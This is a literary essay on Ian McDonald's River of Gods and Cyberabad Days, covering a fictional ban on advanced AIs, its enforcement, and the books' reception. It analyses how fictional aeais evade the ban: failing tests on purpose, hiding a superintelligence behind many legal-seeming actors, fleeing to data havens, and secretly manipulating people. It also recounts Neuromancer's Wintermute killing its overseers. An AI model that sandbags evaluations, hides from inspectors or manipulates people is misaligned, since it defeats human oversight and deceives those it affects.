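# Banned AI and AI rights in Ian McDonald's River of Gods and Cyberabad Days

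## Ian McDonald, the two books and their future India

*River of Gods* (2004) is a science-fiction novel by Ian McDonald, a British writer who lives in Northern Ireland. *Cyberabad Days* (2009) is a collection of his stories from the same world. Both books are set in India around 2047, a century after independence, when the country has broken up into rival states and artificial intelligence is part of daily life. McDonald spells AI "aeai" and uses the word for anything from a simple tutor program to a superintelligence. Aeais above a certain level of intelligence are illegal, and a special police force hunts them down and destroys them. Some of the illegal aeais are far cleverer than the officers who hunt them, and some may have a fair claim to be persons.

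### The writer

McDonald was born in Manchester in 1960, moved to Northern Ireland when he was five and has lived there since. He sold his first story in 1982 to *Extro*, a short-lived Belfast magazine, and spent the money on a guitar, he recalled in *Ian McDonald* (2006), an interview with the trade magazine *Locus*. He wrote partly to pass the time. He told de la Guardia in *Sci-Fi Writer Ian McDonald Talks to CyberPunks.com* that unemployment in Britain stood at three million and was worse in Northern Ireland, so there were no jobs.

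His first novel, *Desolation Road* (1988), about a town on a future Mars, won a Locus Award. In the 1990s he turned to settings that were rare in science fiction. *Chaga* (1995) and its sequels follow alien vegetation spreading across East Africa. He followed *River of Gods* with *Brasyl* (2007) and *The Dervish House* (2010), which is set in Istanbul. He told de la Guardia that in all of these he was interested in the idea that "the future happens everywhere at once" and that different societies do different things with it.

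Machine minds appear in McDonald's fiction from the start. In *Desolation Road*, a scientist crossing the Martian desert finds a sentient terraforming machine, 700 years old and dying. It leaves itself to him, and he takes it apart to build the oasis that becomes the town of Desolation Road. The novel also has AIs with godlike power. The Chaga is a more doubtful case because it is alien and half organic, though The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *McDonald, Ian* describes it as a growth that "may ultimately be sentient".

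### Why India

McDonald told Locus that the idea for *River of Gods* came over lunch in 1999 with his agent, John Parker, and his editor, John Jarrold. They were discussing Rudyard Kipling's *Kim*, the 1901 novel about an orphan boy in British India, and McDonald asked why nobody had written a science-fictional equivalent. Jarrold told him that it was his job to write one. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Ian McDonald*, he remembered the three of them discussing *A Suitable Boy*, *The God of Small Things* and *Midnight's Children*, and did not mention Kipling. The two versions are easy to reconcile. Either way, he wanted to write a big social novel that follows a change through every level of a society.

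McDonald went back to John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968) for the science-fictional half of the plan. He said in SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald* that the novel had impressed him as a teenager because its future was one of the first in the genre that "felt lived in". He wanted the breadth that Brunner got by imitating a mixture of media, and achieved it by telling the story through many characters.

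He also thought India had been overlooked. Americans who think of Asia think of China and Japan, he argued, and nobody ever saw an Indian on *Star Trek*. Meanwhile he was saving web pages about the outsourcing boom. Indian call centres were giving their staff British names and showing them old episodes of *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* so that they could chat with customers on hold. This may have inspired *Town and Country*, the novel's soap opera with an all-aeai cast, though McDonald did not make that connection when he told Locus about the call centres. British Asian culture was also coming into fashion, and he told Lightspeed that he saw a gap in the market and "fully exploited" it.

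McDonald researched *River of Gods* from 1999 and began writing it in 2003, after a trip to India. He was there during that year's cricket World Cup final, and sailed down the Ganges for three days, camping on sandbars, to Varanasi, the city at the centre of the novel. He then went to Nepal, which inspired "The Little Goddess", one of the stories in *Cyberabad Days*.

Belfast prepared him in another way. Gevers (2001), in *Future Remix*, had already described him as a writer who sees the contemporary world from the margins, and McDonald says much the same of himself. He calls Northern Ireland England's last colony, with the usual post-colonial troubles of separatists, unionists and terrorists. He grew up in a place where guards frisked shop customers for incendiaries, and where people learned to tell a stranger's religion from tiny signs because a mistake could be fatal. He told Lightspeed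 that conflicting belief systems produce tension, and that tension produces a story. He also learned from the peace process to let the "enemy" speak and to find out what they want. He told Locus this about Northern Ireland and did not mention aeais, but readers may well connect it with *River of Gods*, where the law leaves no room for such a conversation with them.

### The world of 2047

About a dozen states have replaced the Republic of India. The two that matter most are Bharat, whose capital is Varanasi, and Awadh, whose capital is Delhi. The monsoon has failed and the drought is in its third year. Awadh is building a dam upriver on the Ganges and massing troops to protect it, while the Bengalis tow ice from the Antarctic, hoping to change the weather. Bharat's prime minister, Sajida Rana, lets herself be drawn towards a war over water, partly to save her government from a Hindu fundamentalist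 party led by N. K. Jivanjee. Yee (2006) noted in his review *River of Gods* that slums still lie next to gleaming new cities, and that Western backpackers still come for the same reasons as before.

Other changes affect bodies and families. Genetic engineers produce children who are highly intelligent, free of disease, and age at half the normal rate. People call them Brahmins, after the Hindu priestly class, and Publishers Weekly described them as a new caste. Some adults, called "nutes", have had surgeons remove their sex altogether; their pronoun is "yt". Women are scarce. Accounts usually give a ratio of four men to every woman, but differ on its scope and cause. Zeno Agency's *Ian McDonald’s RIVER OF GODS is a now a SF Masterwork!*, a page from McDonald's literary agents, gives it for the whole population. Dan Hartland, reviewing *Cyberabad Days* in Strange Horizons, an online magazine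 of science fiction and criticism, gives it for Delhi and blames the middle class's use of genetic manipulation to have sons. Yee attributes the shortage to selective abortion.

Aeais are part of this society at every level, and the most visible are television stars. Each character in *Town and Country* is an aeai, and so is the "actor" who supposedly plays it. Cory Doctorow, in Boing Boing's *Ian McDonald's brilliant new novel, River of Gods* (2004), called the result a "meta-soap", in which gossip magazines follow the marriages and indiscretions of the bodiless actors. These aeais are legal, but the Hamilton Acts, American laws that other states are pressed to adopt, forbid more capable ones, and officers known as Krishna Cops enforce the ban.

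### Nine or ten lives

McDonald tells the story of *River of Gods* through nine or ten characters who mostly do not know one another. Publishers Weekly counted nine, Mark Teppo listed ten in his Strange Horizons review, and Zeno Agency has used both numbers. The counts differ because of one character, Aj. Pyr, the American publisher, names nine people by occupation and then adds "And so is Aj", as if she belonged to some other category.

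McDonald explained the method to SFFWorld with the old Indian tale of the blind men and the elephant, each of whom feels one part of the animal and takes it for the whole. At the heart of the plot is a conspiracy, and a conspiracy works only if it is very hard for any one person to see all of it. Several of the characters never do. Seven of them have a direct bearing on the aeais:

- Mr Nandha is a Krishna Cop in Varanasi. His neglected wife, Parvati, has a story of her own.
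- Thomas Lull is an American AI scientist who has gone into hiding in a village on the coast of Kerala. He created Alterre, a computer simulation of evolution on Earth.
- Lisa Durnau, another American scientist, travels into space to examine an object inside an asteroid. It is far older than the solar system, and a message from it sends her to India to find Lull.
- Aj, a young woman searching for her parents, meets Lull first. She can see the pasts and futures of strangers, and she can halt military robots by raising her hand.
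- Najia Askarzadah is a Swedish-Afghan journalist who badly wants to be present when history happens. Jivanjee leaks information to her, and she interviews the aeai stars of *Town and Country*.
- Tal, a nute, designs sets for the programme. Yt becomes involved with Shaheen Badoor Khan, the prime minister's closest adviser, and the relationship puts both yt's career and the government in danger.
- Vishram Ray, a playboy trying to make it as a stand-up comedian in Scotland, comes home to run his father's power company. Its engineers hope to draw energy from other universes, and part of the money comes from Odeco, a secretive investment firm.

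Khan and a small-time gangster named Shiv make up the rest of the ten. The chapters alternate among all ten for most of the book, until McDonald brings them together in a climax of about 150 pages called "Ensemble".

McDonald returned to this future India in the stories of *Cyberabad Days*. In ActuSF's *Une interview de Ian McDonald (anglais)*, he said that he still had unused research and that parts of the setting, such as the Brahmins and the wars that broke up India, needed stories to themselves.

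### Reception

*River of Gods* won the British Science Fiction Association's award for the best novel of 2004 and was nominated for the Hugo and the Arthur C. Clarke Award. McDonald won a Hugo in 2007 for "The Djinn's Wife", a story he later included in *Cyberabad Days*. The novelist Christopher Priest, reviewing *River of Gods* in the *Guardian*, called it "a staggering achievement". Teppo wrote in *Strange Horizons* that it was the first book in a long time he looked forward to reading again. *Time magazine on Ian McDonald* (2008) records that the essayist Barbara Ehrenreich recommended the novel in *Time*, although its 600 pages and Hindi glossary had initially put her off.

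Even admirers found *River of Gods* hard going. Priest, quoted by Hartland, joked that it is less a page-turner than a "turn-page-back book". McDonald drops the reader into Varanasi with little explanation, and the Indian columnist Gautham Shenoy (2016), in *What'll India look like in 2047?*, thought the novel gets easier only after the first hundred pages. The difficulty does not seem to have hurt the book's standing, since Gollancz reissued it on 19 March 2020 in SF Masterworks, its series of science fiction classics.

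### A Western author writing India

McDonald told SFFWorld about a long argument online over what business a Westerner had writing about Indian culture. He summarised the objection as one about power, with a writer from the rich world exploiting a poorer one. He answered that his critics had not read the book, and that he was the one "living in the British Empire's last colony", which did not fit their account. He conceded that the argument had made him think about what he writes, and said he would hate to discourage Indian science fiction authors.

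McDonald's reply about Northern Ireland is weaker than he seems to have thought. A childhood in Belfast may well teach a writer to notice how empires end, but it isn't evidence that his Varanasi is accurate, and it doesn't help an Indian novelist find a publisher. In the same interview, he repeated a wry remark that is uncomfortably close to his critics' worry. The producer who had bought the film rights said McDonald had settled the terrain so thoroughly that it would be a long time before anyone else tackled it.

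McDonald has better support on accuracy, much of it from India. Pradeep Sebastian of *The Hindu* had passed the book over several times, assuming it was another foreigner's lightweight take on the country. According to *India's National Newspaper on the River*, a blog post about his review, he came to think it "the definitive thriller set in India". He was comparing it mostly with thrillers by other foreigners, which slightly weakens the compliment. The *Times of India* called it "not bad for a firang", or foreigner. Shenoy, "speaking as an Indian", vouched for McDonald's research into the culture, its philosophies and its dark underbelly.

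Some readers elsewhere were less sure. couchtomoon (2015), in *Rich and Dazzling*, enjoyed the novel but warned other outsiders that it could define only McDonald's visions of change, never India. A reviewer on Worlds Without End's *River of Gods* page suspected that the setting was a gimmick, since McDonald later wrote about Brazil and Turkey, and felt that the book had only reinforced existing preconceptions. McDonald himself became somewhat uneasy about the pattern, saying in 2014 that he had not wanted to go on writing about "the developing economy of the year".

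Of the reviewers, Hartland defended McDonald most fully. He compared *Cyberabad Days* with the stories of Vandana Singh, who grew up in New Delhi, and conceded that McDonald's books are about India but not of it, and that McDonald writes mainly for Westerners. But he argued that McDonald knows this and shows it in the fiction. In "Kyle Meets the River", an American boy realises that he is an alien in the country, a tourist who finds it all very cool. Such self-awareness is tactful, but an author can have it and still get a place wrong. Hartland's other point, that McDonald's future grows out of the cultures that came before it, is stronger because it suggests that India is more than scenery in the books. Bigots insult the nutes with *hijra*, the existing word for South Asia's third gender, and the engineered children take over the name of an old caste.

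Winter (2012), in *Epistemic Polyverses and the Subaltern*, read *River of Gods* together with *Chaga* (under its American title, *Evolution's Shore*) as fiction about a postcolonial world-system. Banerjee (2016), in *Crossing the Border*, argued that the two Indian books depart from the Orientalism of mainstream Western science fiction, which habitually treats Asia as an exotic backdrop. Banerjee acknowledged flaws in the books but thought McDonald's empathetic approach was a good one for writing across cultures. He also warned that relying too heavily on "native informants" can create false expectations. That warning presumably applies to the reviews in *The Hindu* and the *Times of India*, which are good evidence that the setting convinced some well-read Indians, though others in so large a country will disagree.

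### Film and television

No adaptation of *River of Gods* seems to have reached the screen. Gizmodo's *The movie version of Ian McDonald’s futuristic Bollywood epic* reports that McDonald blogged in 2005 that he had sold the film rights. He mentioned the sale again to SFFWorld shortly before *Brasyl* came out in May 2007. In 2011 Jai Khanna, an executive at the Los Angeles company Brillstein Partners, said that the film was "on the fast track". Anthony Dorment and Susan Cherian were to produce it, and the screenplay would go to directors after it was polished. McDonald knew little more, but he told Gizmodo that Dorment had optioned the book about three years earlier and had always meant to make the film in India rather than Hollywood. An option from around 2008 is inconsistent with a sale in 2005, so there were probably two separate deals.

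No further news of the film appears to have followed. In 2015, Gizmodo's *Ian McDonald’s Forthcoming Luna* reported that CBS Television Studios and the producer Shane Brennan had taken the rights to another McDonald novel, *Luna: New Moon*, about feuding industrial families on the Moon.

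## How the ban on advanced AI works and where it fails

The ban depends on a number, called a level, that rates each aeai's intelligence. Reviewers of the books disagree about what the levels mean and where the limit lies.

### The scale of levels

*The Little Goddess* shows aeais at several points on the scale. The story takes place a year or two before *River of Gods*, and its narrator is a Nepalese girl who smuggles aeais for Ashok, a software dealer in Delhi. The simplest machines she meets are security robots with little more intelligence than they need to fly and hunt. Other aeais watch the weather, help run households, or answer questions through a palmer, a glove and earpiece used as a phone.

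The lowest level Ashok mentions by number is 2.6, for an astrology program he calls "rudimentary" and not very smart. It knows only about horoscopes. He also keeps a stable of 2.75s, and boasts that a 2.8 can pass as human 99 percent of the time. Vector, the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association, gives 95 percent for the same level in its review of this story and "The Djinn's Wife". Ashok is trying to impress a possible bride when he gives his figure, so the lower one may be safer. Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald's River of Gods* says that an aeai at level 2.5 seems human 75 percent of the time. If these figures are right, a difference of 0.3 in level separates an aeai that is detected a quarter of the time from one that is rarely detected.

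The astrology program doesn't fit this pattern. At level 2.6 it ought to pass for a person more often than not, but when the narrator asks it who it is, it can't answer, and she decides that it is "not a sentience". Perhaps the level measures some underlying capacity, and the percentages apply only to aeais built for conversation. The narrator also concludes from the newspapers that Awadh will outlaw every aeai "more intelligent than a langur monkey", but a langur would do badly in a Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. So the law seems to treat a narrow tool and a convincing imitation of a person as nearly the same thing.

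Mark Teppo's Strange Horizons review puts Generation Three aeais at more than 20,000 times the human baseline, with minds that work through many connected nodes at once. If "Generation Three" means the same as "level 3", the scale rises in small steps to nearly human at 2.8, then reaches something like a god at 3. The term may instead refer to a stage of design. Either way, the scale is most detailed around the point where machines start to resemble people and gives little information about the most powerful machines.

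### Where the limit lies

Much of the disagreement about the limit arises because sources describe different countries' laws. McDonald states explicitly that Bharat bans all AIs above 2.8 and licenses the rest. The American limit is 2.5, according to Green Man Review.

The limit in Awadh is less clear. Shortly before its parliament votes on the Hamilton Acts, Ashok has heard that they will cover "everything above level 2.5", which would match the American rule. Vector says that Awadh outlaws aeais above 2.8. Ashok's figure makes better sense, because Awadh is adopting an American law to please the Americans, but it is only a rumour.

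Shenoy puts the limit at level 3 and says an aeai must reach that level to pass a Turing test. This is hard to reconcile with Ashok's 2.8s, which pass almost every time. Shenoy may have been thinking of Generation Three, which would be illegal under any of these limits. Bharat could also have changed its rule between the story and the novel. The narrator believes she was five in 2034 and is about sixteen when Awadh signs, so the signing happens around 2045, two years before the events of *River of Gods*.

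### The Hamilton Acts

Reviewers disagree about what kind of law the ban is. Yee wrote that a treaty controls artificial intelligence in the novel, while Gavin J. Grant, reviewing it for BookPage, called the ban a United Nations decree. McDonald uses both "Hamilton Acts" and "Hamilton Accords" in the same story, and has Awadh's parliament "ratify" them, as it would a treaty. The simplest reading is that the Acts began as American law and other countries sign up to them one at a time. A binding UN decree would leave Bharat little room to refuse.

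The Americans appear to have two reasons for the ban. Grant reports a fear that AIs will outstrip their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. Ashok, who despises the law, describes a religious objection, saying that Americans talk about "the mockery of a human soul" and regard his aeais as the devil's offspring. The two reasons would justify different limits. Someone worried about extinction would care most about Generation Three and could allow a 2.6 astrologer, while someone who thinks a machine should not counterfeit a soul would want the limit at about the point where the counterfeit becomes convincing. A limit of 2.5 fits the religious objection better, though a cautious regulator might also choose it to leave a wide margin below the dangerous levels.

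The United States uses trade to spread the law. According to Green Man Review, it threatens sanctions against countries that do not adopt similar limits, and it also offers rewards. In *The Little Goddess*, Awadh wants Most Favoured Nation status, which would give it better terms of trade. Its parliament is due to vote at ten in the morning, and the prime minister and the American ambassador are to announce the trade package at noon the same day.

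Ashok was sure this would never happen. He argued that Awadh's economy was built on information technology and that one district of Delhi had more graduates than all of California. The Americans themselves needed his 2.8s, he said, and nobody could match Awadh at quantum cryptography. He wrongly assumed that the industry's value to the country would protect it in parliament. He later admitted that politicians would listen to a family building a dam that guaranteed the water supply for fifty years before they listened to a man with a collection of suspect software.

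Bharat has more to lose, because by Ashok's estimate a quarter of its foreign exchange comes from licensing the all-aeai soap opera *Town and Country*. It will not sign the Acts, but it doesn't want to antagonise Washington, so it sets its own ceiling of 2.8, licenses everything below that, and posts Krishna Cops at the airports and railway stations. The ceiling is high enough to allow very lifelike actors, which is presumably why Bharat chose it. The narrator thinks the policing is hopeless, "like trying to hold back the Ganga with your fingers".

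Ashok's 2.6 and his 2.75s would be illegal in Awadh under the rumoured limit, but they fall below Bharat's ceiling. Once they are smuggled across the border, the offence would seem to be the missing licence, and he could in principle have applied for one. McDonald says little about how an owner gets a licence or what it costs, but Ashok may have expected Bharat to refuse, or to tell Awadh where he was.

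### How the Krishna Cops hunt

Mr Nandha, the Krishna Cop in *River of Gods*, catches aeais using other aeais named after the Hindu gods Saraswati, Ganesha, Kali and Indra. Shenoy says these programs are more powerful than the aeais they pursue, and help him catch and kill them. Nandha also carries what Strange Horizons calls a "god gun", which holds digital versions of the deities and can bring down people and machines.

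The act is officially called excommunication, and a government ministry orders it, according to Irenees' *Happy Birthday, India!*, an article on a peace-studies website. In practice, the officer's own software disables or destroys the illegal program. The term is milder than the act, since a person excommunicated by a church stays alive and may be taken back, but an aeai has no such prospect. Teppo found it ironic that this job goes to Nandha, who spends his days among digital gods but treats the rogue Generation Three aeai he is chasing as a threat, never as something sacred. As his marriage falters, he concentrates harder on the hunt.

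*The Little Goddess* shows the work of ordinary Krishna Cops up close, and it looks much like catching drug smugglers. On a flight to Varanasi, the narrator notices a young man who keeps checking his breast pocket. He has two or so specialist 2.85 AIs on a palmer, just over Bharat's limit. After they land, officers at the airport notice him too and close in at passport control. He runs for the glass doors, the officers shout and draw their weapons, and the hall goes silent. The narrator keeps her head down and doesn't see what happens to him.

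The police have caught a courier who looked nervous, but the narrator is also carrying aeais. Surgeons on a converted gas carrier, moored beyond the reach of Kerala's patrol boats, have put protein processors in her skull that only the highest-resolution scans can detect. Ashok loads an aeai by touching her forehead with his palmer glove, and a young woman in Varanasi removes it the same way. An immigration officer looks at the narrator's papers, assumes she is another bride looking for a husband, and lets her through.

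They are much better prepared for her last run, when she has five aeais in her head. The hunt goes like this:

1. Krishna Cops line the exit ramps at Varanasi station, with uniformed police and robots behind them. They scan every passenger with palmers, while armed officers and riot-control robots close off the far end of the platform.
2. The narrator cannot pass the scanners, so she silently begs for help. One of her five aeais is an architectural program that once made a simulation of the station. It shows her a drain under a hatch behind the tea stall, and she crawls out through the sewage.
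3. Across the city, a plainclothes Krishna Cop leads police with an arrest warrant to the house of Ashok's contact. The young woman jumps from a window and runs. A robot leaps from a rooftop, catches up with her in a few strides and cuts off her head.
4. In Delhi, police arrest Ashok. A television channel reports the two operations as a gesture of friendship between Bharat and Awadh, and cuts away before the robot strikes.
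5. The narrator empties Ashok's account and believes that hunter aeais are now after her. She avoids the main stations, takes an unlicensed taxi and then country buses, and reaches a small border post, where the officer waves her into Nepal without looking at her identity card.

The operation succeeds against the humans, because Ashok's business is finished and other dealers will have seen the news. But every aeai on that last run escapes, and one of them provides the way out.

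### Where the ban fails

The best-known criticism of the ban comes from an aeai, the leading actor in *Town and Country*, who tells the journalist Najia Askarzadah that any aeai able to pass a Turing test "is smart enough to know to fail it". Shenoy points out that Askarzadah does not grasp how important this is. If aeais are killed for scoring too high, the examiners will catch only those that are honest or too slow to see the danger.

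The remark claims too much. To fail on purpose, an aeai has to know that it is being tested, understand what the result will mean, and want to survive. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee any of these. The aeai must also fail the way a real 2.4 would, with every examiner. A defender of the ban could answer that inspectors should stop relying on conversation and examine an aeai's code, hardware and electricity use, which are harder to disguise.

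The plot still supports the actor's point, though in a slightly different way. Vector reveals that *Town and Country* and its whole cast belong to a single superintelligent aeai. Inspectors could test each actor separately, find nothing illegal, and be right each time. So the deception goes beyond deliberately failing a test, and an inspector who examined each actor's code might miss it too.

Data havens, where illegal aeais can shelter or run out of the law's reach, are a more ordinary problem. Ashok runs one in Delhi, and when he first considers what he would do if Awadh signed, he answers that "there's always Bharat". In *River of Gods* the Generation Three aeais take refuge in Bharat's havens, as Vector notes, so a ban that covers most of the world still leaves them somewhere to live. Each country that signs also makes holding out more profitable for the rest, because they face less competition.

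A defender of the ban can reasonably reply that a ban can begin with gaps and close them as more countries join. Awadh did give in, and even Bharat accepted a ceiling it would not have chosen freely. This works as long as diplomats can close the gaps before dangerous aeais develop, but in the novel the aeais develop first.

couchtomoon doubted that the illegal trade would look the way it does in the novel. Poverty, petty crime and a large population of students would surely produce a whole subculture of young people taking robots apart and reprogramming them, couchtomoon argued, and not just an underground industry under one mobster. *The Little Goddess* partly makes up for this. On the narrator's last train, every second passenger seems to be a smuggler, and the boy at the airport is a small-time crook who dreams of becoming a dealer. But they only carry software, and the workshops that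 couchtomoon missed are still missing. If they existed, the ban would be even harder to enforce, because closing the borders does nothing about an aeai that someone has built at home.

The ban also requires the state to keep some of what it forbids, because Nandha needs aeais stronger than the ones he hunts. The state can do this without hypocrisy, since police forces carry weapons that citizens may not own, and a program under constant supervision is safer than one on the run. But if the reason for the ban is that a clever enough aeai will escape its makers, a ministry's aeai could escape as well. The method is also limited, because a program that could overpower a mind 20,000 times above the human baseline would probably be a Generation Three itself, and a weaker one would need luck or a very narrow speciality. The plot shows that Nandha depends on these programs, but the danger that they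 might turn on him is an inference from the premise.

Finally, the ban gives aeais a reason to hide. An aeai over the limit cannot register, pay a fine or ask for a hearing, so it gains nothing by coming forward. Grant considered the survival of the high-level AIs central to *River of Gods* and thought readers could see them as symbols of any group that suffers discrimination. A defender of the ban could say that a superintelligence with its own plans would hide from anyone able to switch it off, whatever the law said, and that the ban at least makes someone responsible for looking for it. That may be true of some aeais, but the plot can't settle it because nobody in power offers them a legal way to exist. The plot does show that aeais can hide, and that the police learn very little about the ones they force into hiding.

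### Other fictional bans

Shenoy and Irenees compare the Krishna Cops to blade runners, the hunters of artificial humans in Ridley Scott's 1982 film. McDonald was working in an old tradition, and three earlier novels handle a ban on AI quite differently.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), companies openly own powerful AIs, but letting one make itself smarter is a crime. Agents of the Turing Registry, who operate under international treaties, are ready to wipe any AI that tries. This rule targets the step that people fear most, which makes it less arbitrary than McDonald's limit of 2.5. It fails because an AI named Wintermute hires humans to remove its restraints. When three Turing agents arrest one of them, a hacker named Case, Wintermute kills the agents with machines under its control. The smugglers in *The Little Goddess* move aeais for money and choose the cargo themselves, whereas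 Wintermute employs the humans who help it, and most of them don't know what they are working for.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) has the most successful ban of the four. After a revolt against thinking machines, humanity adopts a religious commandment against making a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". Herbert needs no equivalent of the Krishna Cops, because almost everyone regards such machines with horror. Specially trained people called Mentats do the calculations, and the ban lasts for some ten thousand years. It weakens in the sequels, where the engineers of the planet Ix sell machines that come close to breaking it and eventually replace the human navigators of starships. The Hamilton Acts have a religious side too, but the Americans are extending them to countries that mostly do not share their horror, so a man like Ashok obeys only while the police are watching.

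In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), androids are legal as servants on the colony planets but illegal on Earth. Bounty hunters attached to the police "retire" those that come back, a euphemism much like McDonald's "excommunicate". The hunters identify androids by asking upsetting questions, mostly about cruelty to animals, and measuring involuntary reactions in the face and eyes. These reactions are hard to fake, so the test is close to what a defender of McDonald's ban would want. But the manufacturer keeps improving its androids, some androids run a fake police station in San Francisco, and the hunters worry that a human with damaged empathy could fail the test and be killed by mistake. In *Blade Runner*, Scott's film of the book, the makers also limit the androids to four years of life, and one returns to Earth to demand more and kills the man who designed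 him.

Unlike Dick's androids, which survive by passing for human, McDonald's aeais are in danger if they pass too well, so a clever one is safest if it seems less intelligent than it is.

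## What the AIs are and why they leave

### Minds made of smaller minds

The Turing test measures aeais against people, and McDonald doubted that the comparison was very useful. In his Lightspeed interview, from about 2012, he said that people tend to imagine an AI as a miniature human, "a brain in a box", that thinks as they do about the same things. He found this unconvincing because human intelligence evolved in response to a particular physical and social environment, and a disembodied mind would have none of the same constraints. If it did think like a person, he argued, it would be a copy of an intelligence and not one "in its own right".

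He then asked what constraints software has instead. Human intelligence stays in one place, and its information degrades with time. A program can travel if someone carries the laptop it runs on, or it can copy itself to another machine any number of times. McDonald did not discuss what copying would do to a mind. The original stays where it is unless somebody deletes it, so an aeai that fled a raid by copying itself would leave an identical aeai behind for the police to find.

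McDonald also imagined that a huge AI might consist of thousands of smaller ones, none of them fully conscious of belonging to anything larger. Neurons are also unaware of the brain they belong to, but unlike a neuron, part of a large aeai can hold a conversation and have a name, a career and opinions. McDonald used the pattern again for the nanotechnology in *The Dervish House*. While researching that book, he had seen an exhibition of religious writing at the British Museum that included Jewish micrography, in which a scribe forms one large Hebrew letter from many small ones.

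His argument about environments leaves out the social environment. An aeai never goes hungry, but people build it, give it work and talk to it. An aeai that has spent years producing soap opera for an Indian audience might well pick up human habits of thought.

Reviewers often connect the books with the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds people's ability to understand or control it. Anders Monsen, who reviewed *River of Gods* in 2007 for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, thought the idea mattered far more in the novel than in cyberpunk from the 1980s and early 1990s. McDonald does not discuss the Singularity in his Lightspeed or SFFWorld interviews. His account of AI is about how a mind is put together and leaves out runaway self-improvement.

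Neither interview covers whether real governments should restrict AI. Both took place at least a decade before ChatGPT made that a common question for novelists. The fictional ban is poor evidence of McDonald's opinion, because he gives the best line against it to an aeai, which has an interest in opposing it.

### Gods and djinns

McDonald told Lightspeed that the more he thought about AI, the more it resembled the Hindu pantheon. Small gods build up into bigger gods, and those into still bigger ones, up to the Trimurti, the trinity of Brahma, Vishnu and Shiva. The pattern also runs downwards. It pleased him "aesthetically" to have found a non-Western model. He was looking for a structure that would suit a novel and did not suggest that Hindu theology predicts how software will develop.

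The model simplifies Hinduism. In the non-dualist schools, the gods are appearances of a single reality, Brahman, which was whole to begin with, rather than parts that add up to something greater. McDonald seems to know this. Shenoy notes that he called the second part of the novel "Sat Chid Ekam Brahma", a phrase from a mantra that describes Brahman as being, consciousness and one. The difference matters when a Krishna Cop destroys a small aeai. A large mind made up of small ones has lost a piece of itself, whereas one that only appears as them may have lost very little and can take on another appearance.

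In Islamic tradition, God made djinns from fire, and they live unseen alongside people, with families and quarrels of their own. The narrator of "The Djinn's Wife" uses the word for aeais and, in a passage that Vector quotes, calls Delhi "City of Djinns". Comparing aeais with gods helps explain how a large one is built and why people might worship or fear it. A djinn is more like a neighbour that people can bargain with, offend or even marry, though they may not understand what it wants.

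Of the reviewers, Teppo took the religious side of the novel most seriously. He borrowed the idea of a point where the sacred touches the profane from Mircea Eliade, a historian of religion. He argued that India suited a novel about God and the machine because it readily accepts supernatural beings and is increasingly important in computing. Gary Whitehouse made a similar point about the novel's physics in Green Man Review. The theory that each choice creates a new universe can seem to fit the Hindu cycle of rebirth, which also depends on a person's choices. The resemblance is limited, because karma gives people what their conduct has earned, while a branching universe would produce good and bad outcomes regardless.

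Monsen thought the mythology got in the way of the novel's theory that AIs will not think like humans. He complained that the novel makes much of this theory, but McDonald "never breaks free of the anthropomorphism of AIs". In his view, they behave like people, or like the gods and monsters that people invented and gave human emotions. A reader on TinyCat's *Cyberabad Days* page also complained that the AIs in the stories have "petty desires", but suspected that the Generation Threes would be different if McDonald showed more of them.

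McDonald has a partial defence against Monsen. Most of the aeais that readers meet are actors, matchmakers or diplomats, whose job is to seem human. That doesn't explain the Generation Threes, but two of the things they want, survival and freedom from interference, would be useful to almost any mind with plans. Their curiosity about people is harder to defend, because at times it looks very like a novelist's.

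### *Town and Country*, Aj and Alterre

McDonald told SFFWorld that the soap opera *Town and Country* is as much a character in the novel as any of the humans. According to Vector, the superintelligence behind the soap uses the programme and its players to find out how people turn their lives into stories. This method is limited because the aeai makes up the stories itself. It can learn what an audience enjoys, but it cannot check its dramas against a life it did not invent.

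This is why it takes an interest in the journalist Najia Askarzadah. Late in the novel it shows her a childhood she had suppressed. In a passage Teppo quotes, she decides that it acted out of the "genuine, touching" curiosity of "a djinn made of stories", not out of cruelty or to gain time, and that it wanted something it could believe it had not made up.

Najia may be too generous. She is guessing at the aeai's motives, and she had already failed to notice that the politician N. K. Jivanjee was using her. *2004 BSFA* (2011), a post on a blog about prize-winning science fiction, points out that powerful aeais turn out to have been manipulating all the characters. Even if the curiosity was sincere, the aeai went into her buried memories without asking. But her account of an aeai curious about her childhood is hard to reconcile with Monsen's claim that the AIs are as indifferent to human concerns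 as humans are to ants.

Vector describes Aj as a tool for aeais trying to understand humanity, as *Town and Country* is. Teppo mentions a whispering flow of data that haunts her, which suggests that her seemingly supernatural powers come from the aeais. She would know about strangers because the aeais can read their records, and she would be able to stop a robot because the aeais can give it orders. Her knowledge of the future is harder to explain this way, unless it is very good forecasting.

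Aj also fits McDonald's argument about bodies. If living in bodies and among other people makes people what they are, an aeai could watch or write soap opera for ever and still miss most of human life. It would need somebody like Aj, who can be tired, frightened and fond of people. She sets out to find her biological parents without knowing what she is for, much as the small aeais don't know that they belong to a larger mind. The aeais complain, with reason, that the law treats thinking beings as equipment, but they have treated Aj in much the same way.

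In Alterre, the simulation of evolution that Thomas Lull created, programmers supply an environment instead of designing a mind, and digital life adapts to it. Alterre resembles Tierra, a real experiment that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote a short program that could copy itself with occasional errors, and parasites he had not written soon evolved. McDonald makes Alterre vast enough to explore. Randy Stafford, another of the TinyCat reviewers, notes that the American boy in "Kyle Meets the River" spends a lot of time there before he sees the India outside his compound, which is just as strange to him. In the novel, Lisa Durnau notices a catastrophe approaching in Alterre shortly before one happens in her own world.

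Lull's name probably refers to Ramon Llull, the medieval Majorcan philosopher who tried to generate truths by turning paper discs marked with concepts. Whitehouse says that Lull disappeared four years before the story begins, apparently after losing the fight against the laws that limit AI. He is one of the people best able to understand the Generation Threes, but he is in a coastal village while they prepare to leave. When Aj arrives, he protects her as he would any lost girl. The aeais made their plans long before he realises what she is.

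Durnau, Lull's former student and lover, makes a different mistake. Shenoy says the scientists Durnau joins in space at first take the sphere inside the asteroid for the remains of a black hole, but it turns out to be the work of AIs. She has gone there to study a puzzle in physics, but it has more to do with the field she and Lull worked in. Both are clever and well-meaning, but neither has any say over what governments or aeais decide.

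### How the aeais get out

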